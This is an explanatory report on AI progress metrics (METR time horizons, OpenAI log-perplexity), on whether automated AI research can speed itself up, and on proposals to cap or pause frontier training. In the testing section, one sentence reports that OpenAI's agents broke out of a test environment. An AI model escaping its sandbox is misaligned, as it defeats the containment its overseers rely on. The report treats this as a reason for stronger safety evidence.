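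Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of the earlier models in this table, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* those of the three models from November 2025 to February 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
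| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but cautions that the increase could be an artefact.

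The choice of tasks affects the result. In January 2026, METR remeasured several older models on a new, larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) reports that the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

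#### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not estimate its horizon with any precision. Lee cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

As the long tasks ran out, technical choices in the analysis mattered more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which reduced the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The estimates for earlier models changed less.

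The measured gain also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only 6% longer. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would have seen little difference between the two models.

#### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

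At that rate, the horizon would grow by about 60% in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is a doubling every four months, so GPT-6 Astra is close to the trend. However, the two measurements used different sets of tasks, and the February one was very uncertain.

Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

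#### Benchmarks and real work

Horizons on real tasks are much shorter. Naam estimates from the companies' published data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from the Epoch index give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, close to METR's figure.

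Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam argues that this is not enough to explain a difference of 33 or 41 times.

The rate of improvement is harder to dispute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* compares its agents' success on research tasks in March and October 2026:

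| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures neither confirm nor rule out the almost fourfold increase that METR's trend would give. Naam finds that growth between June and October was much slower than the trend, but at an 80% success rate. Researchers may also have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved, which would affect both comparisons.

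### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

The Epoch index and METR's horizons test finished models, so they cannot separate gains in pretraining from gains in post-training. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures concern the base models alone. The exact definition is:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)**

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% to the correct tokens in a three-token text, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, here 2.9. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens.

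The table shows the values that OpenAI gives for three of its models. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are the usual choice:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The first model to produce "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the decline after GPT-4 came from GPT-5.3 onwards, as thezvi observed. The drop from GPT-4's level to 0.76 is nearly twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of it happened within a year.

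#### The flat years

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the 50% time horizon grew almost 90-fold, from 4 minutes to 5.9 hours. If OpenAI's base models hardly improved in that time, nearly all of the gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning before each answer.

Pretraining research may have advanced even though the line is flat. A developer can use better methods to reach the same log-perplexity with a smaller, cheaper model. The formula for effective computation would count that saving as progress, but log-perplexity would not show it.

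Large base models can also help improve other models without being released to customers. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported widespread disappointment with the latest large training runs, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. But it also cited SemiAnalysis's claim that Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, some of Sonnet's improvement in post-training came from Opus's better base model.

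#### The fall in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. The fall shows that pretraining had not reached its limit, contrary to what many people suspected after GPT-4.5.

The improvement is much less visible in the Epoch index. On OpenAI's version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been only slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. Some of the gains that used to come from post-training may now come from better base models, or the index may understate those models' effect.

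One test does point to a large change in what models can do without extended reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The 15-to-40-minute estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the tasks, and post-training may also have helped it.

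OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links the new mathematical results to the lower log-perplexity. But thezvi points out that many things improved at the same time, so a better base model may not have been the cause.

### Objections to the series

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers. But if a developer adds more code to its training data, its models will improve faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general abilities.

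OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have hidden some progress in the flat part of the curve after GPT-4. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a passage of code into 250 tokens and a new one splits it into 225. If both models have a total prediction error of 225 for the passage, the old model averages 0.90 per token and the new model averages 1.00. The new model looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI has not said whether it adjusted the figures.

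If Toby Ord is right that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The small test sample makes each value less certain, but every model predicted the same text, and the fall continued over several models. A more plausible explanation is a change in the training data that made all the later models better at code. thezvi doubts the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

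Nobody knows the lowest possible value, either. Some tokens are impossible to predict with certainty, because a programmer could have written the same function in several ways. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same change would remove only a quarter. The numbers therefore don't show how much room for improvement is left.

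Log-perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Letting a model reason before it answers can greatly improve its results but leaves its base model's score unchanged. Google DeepMind researchers note in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model can lower its score by accurately predicting a common mistake.

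Comparisons between companies are possible only under special conditions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that the company's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, which is not generally true of other developers.

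Measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token removes the tokenizer problem. In the example above, both models have a total error of 225 for the same passage, so they would get the same score. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compares base models this way on code, science, mathematics and general questions. The companies would still need to agree on a set of texts that none of them had used for training.

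## Whether the development cycle can speed itself up

AI models now do some of the research that goes into their successors. If better models make that research faster, each development cycle could be shorter or more productive than the last. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI models take over a growing share of AI research.
2. With their help, developers find better training methods sooner.
3. Better methods lead to better models, which can do still more of the research.
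4. Each cycle therefore takes less time than the previous one or adds more capability.

A development cycle that speeds itself up is usually called recursive self-improvement, but two researchers at METR (2026) point out that people use the term differently. Some mean any feedback from a model's capabilities into the development of the next model. Others mean only feedback strong enough to accelerate progress, or research that no longer needs people.

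### When progress would accelerate

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Each improvement tends to use up an easy idea, so the next one takes more work. Suppose better models raise research output 1.5-fold every time algorithmic efficiency doubles, but each new doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. The pace then changes by a factor *r* with every doubling:

**r = growth in research output ÷ growth in the work needed = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75**

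The next doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.75 times as long, or a third longer. If the first takes six months, the others follow like this:

| Months needed | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 10.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 19.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| All five | 57.9 | 30.0 | 20.2 |

With *r* at 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months. Nothing can improve without limit, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The practical effect would depend on how far models improved before it fell.

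The example keeps the number of human researchers and chips constant, but staff at frontier developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of chips about 3.3-fold. This growth can keep progress steady, or speed it up, even when *r* is below 1. So a company developing models faster than before doesn't show that the process can sustain itself.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates without extra people or chips if:

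**direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1**

The direct effect is how much existing methods contribute to discovering new ones without AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, so they have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. The part in brackets is AI's contribution, which has to make up the difference. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the models improved, even complete automation of research would not be enough.

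### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. thezvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude has taken over so far.

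OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

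OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000.

Epoch AI calculated in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, because after another year the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million a day. Part of the increase may have been a one-time jump. Willison notes that the median was roughly level at $150 to $165 in early summer and climbed steeply from late July, and he guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

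All of these figures come from the companies' own data. They show that researchers have handed a lot of work to AI, but spending and running time are inputs to research and don't measure its results.

### How much faster research has become

Individual researchers report much larger gains than their companies achieve. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

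Amdahl's law explains why gains shrink on the way from one task to a whole project. Suppose a project is half coding and half other work, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) = 1.8

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more code, the people who had to review it became the bottleneck.

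Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Studies of other programmers and technical workers have found smaller effects, though with older tools. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been before, gave the lowest answers. In a trial in early 2025, AI had made open-source developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, some of the same developers needed 18% less time with AI, and new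 recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but the true gain may be larger because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most tended to be missing from the sample.

#### Anthropic's pace of progress

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found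 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR then estimated in its own investigation that the pace in October was about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that different analyses of the test scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4.

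METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

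Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

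#### OpenAI's pace of progress

OpenAI gives automation less credit for its recent progress in pretraining. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, attributes the smaller part of the steep fall in log-perplexity in 2026 to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. This is consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because METR looked at finished models rather than base models and believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

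Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of agents' success on real research tasks as essentially flat, which would be odd if AI were transforming the work. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July. Naam's reading is harder to defend given OpenAI's later figures, which show success on tasks of two to four hours doubling between March and October. But OpenAI expects its overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

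### What could hold the cycle back

#### Chips for experiments

Experiments already use most of a developer's research chips, and AI agents have to run on some of those same chips. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the developer can test only as many as before, the extra ideas help only when researchers or agents can tell which are worth testing.

Better judgement could partly make up for scarce chips, and so could methods that use less computation per experiment. If a new method halves that computation, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing capacity than in 2025, so the record isn't evidence that agents reduced the need for chips.

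Nobody has measured well how far good ideas can replace experiments. One study tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but its results were inconclusive. Small experiments may become less useful, since some methods save much more computation in large runs than in small ones.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of data, new algorithms, or chips for experiments or training would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

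#### Training a new base model

Even if AI could invent a better pretraining method overnight, the developer would still need weeks or months to train a model with it. Suppose a cycle consists of three months of research followed by three months of training. Making research ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from six months to 3.3, and even instant research would still leave three months of training.

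A developer can also use better algorithms to shorten the training run. If a new method is four times as efficient, the developer could halve the training time and still train a model as good as one that previously took twice the computation. With research ten times as fast, the whole cycle would then take 1.8 months. However, the model would improve less than it would have in a full three-month run.

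In 2025, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought concluded that retraining would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it, because training runs can become shorter as software improves. His analysis assumes that AI has already automated AI research and that the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate, so it doesn't show that either condition will hold.

Not every improvement needs a new base model, either. Agents can also help with post-training, which doesn't have to wait for another pretraining run.

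#### Testing

Safety tests also take time, and AI can't speed up all of them. Outside testers need days or weeks with a model, and some problems appear only after long use.

However, a developer can use a model for research before finishing the tests required for public release. Much of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic comes from models that the company had not released. Slow testing therefore delays customers more than the next round of research. It would delay both equally only if developers applied the same tests before internal use. OpenAI moved some way towards this after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, and now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training.

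### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to see whether the feedback could sustain itself. They rearranged their condition into three factors:

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1**

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so has the effort that goes into research. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.
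- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** This is about 6.5 when one measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the least certain factor. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

The researchers estimate from the productivity gains AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by only about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself yet. In the simple model's terms, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling takes about twice as much effort. If output rises in proportion to effort, *r* is 0.75.

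The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. Using that estimate and leaving the formula's other inputs unchanged would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But efficiency growth that fast would by itself add 15 points a year to the index. The index has actually risen by about that much, so growth in training computation would have contributed nothing. The lower estimate of efficiency growth fits the other figures better.

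The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has risen lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them call the calibration in the METR note a very loose first draft.

#### A temporary acceleration

If *r* did rise above 1, it might not stay there, because AI may speed up some parts of training research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code uses the chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its performance, however capable the AI becomes.

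If training has two parts that each take ten days, and AI can speed up only one, making that part ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 days to 11. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about another day. Progress would come in a spurt and then depend on the part AI cannot speed up.

An acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI learns most easily from tasks whose results a program can check, and many improvements to algorithms can be checked this way. Models could therefore become very good at AI research without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge, which would make the effect on the rest of the economy smaller.

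Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so part of the faster growth came from Anthropic's larger share of the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to work more slowly than research does, because building a data center takes longer than testing an algorithm.

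Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. The trend could stall, efficiency could keep rising while people set the direction, or AI could fully take over its own improvement. The company considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far, and it believes it is on the second path. But growth that depends on a scarce input can look smooth until the input runs short, so the absence of flattening is weak evidence against a stall in the next few years.

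### Proposals to limit the pace

Pachocki expects the decisive change to come from AI research on pretraining, not from gradually replacing human researchers. He bases this on OpenAI's experience in mathematics, where a better base model suddenly began to solve one open problem after another. People in deep learning have often overlooked simple ideas for years, so he thinks a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable "as soon as 2027".

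Pachocki partly acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A person or a program can check a mathematical proof with little computation, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments. AI might produce ideas for pretraining as quickly as proofs and still have to wait for chips to test them.

#### A limit based on perplexity

An OpenAI post proposes that developers agree on a first limit, measured by log-perplexity and other indicators. They would not train models beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects major new abilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

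A cap on perplexity would still apply as algorithms improved, unlike a cap on training computation, which would gradually lose its effect. But perplexity misses gains from post-training and is hard to compare between companies.

#### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic had called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development before Amodei's appeal of September 12. He argued that safety measures needed to catch up. His proposals included outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers, and international cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

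One argument against slowing down is that it would also delay the benefits, including safety research. OpenAI says automated researchers could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and build defences against dangerous AI agents. Pachocki agrees that AI will contribute, but doubts that safety research will keep up with full-speed pretraining. If he is right, developers could let AI speed up safety research while holding back the training of more capable models.

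Competition is a harder problem, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind, and others have reason to suspect that it hasn't slowed down. Anthropic's own pace roughly doubled in the year Amodei made his appeal. To verify a slowdown, outsiders would need to see internal data. METR's investigation showed that a company can allow this, but also that little of the evidence may reach the public.

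Limits on some models can also shift work to others instead of reducing it. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra on August 7, the computing capacity used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. An agreement that restricted only the most advanced models could therefore leave nearly all of a developer's chips in use for research, including experiments that would help it train the next model once the limit was lifted.
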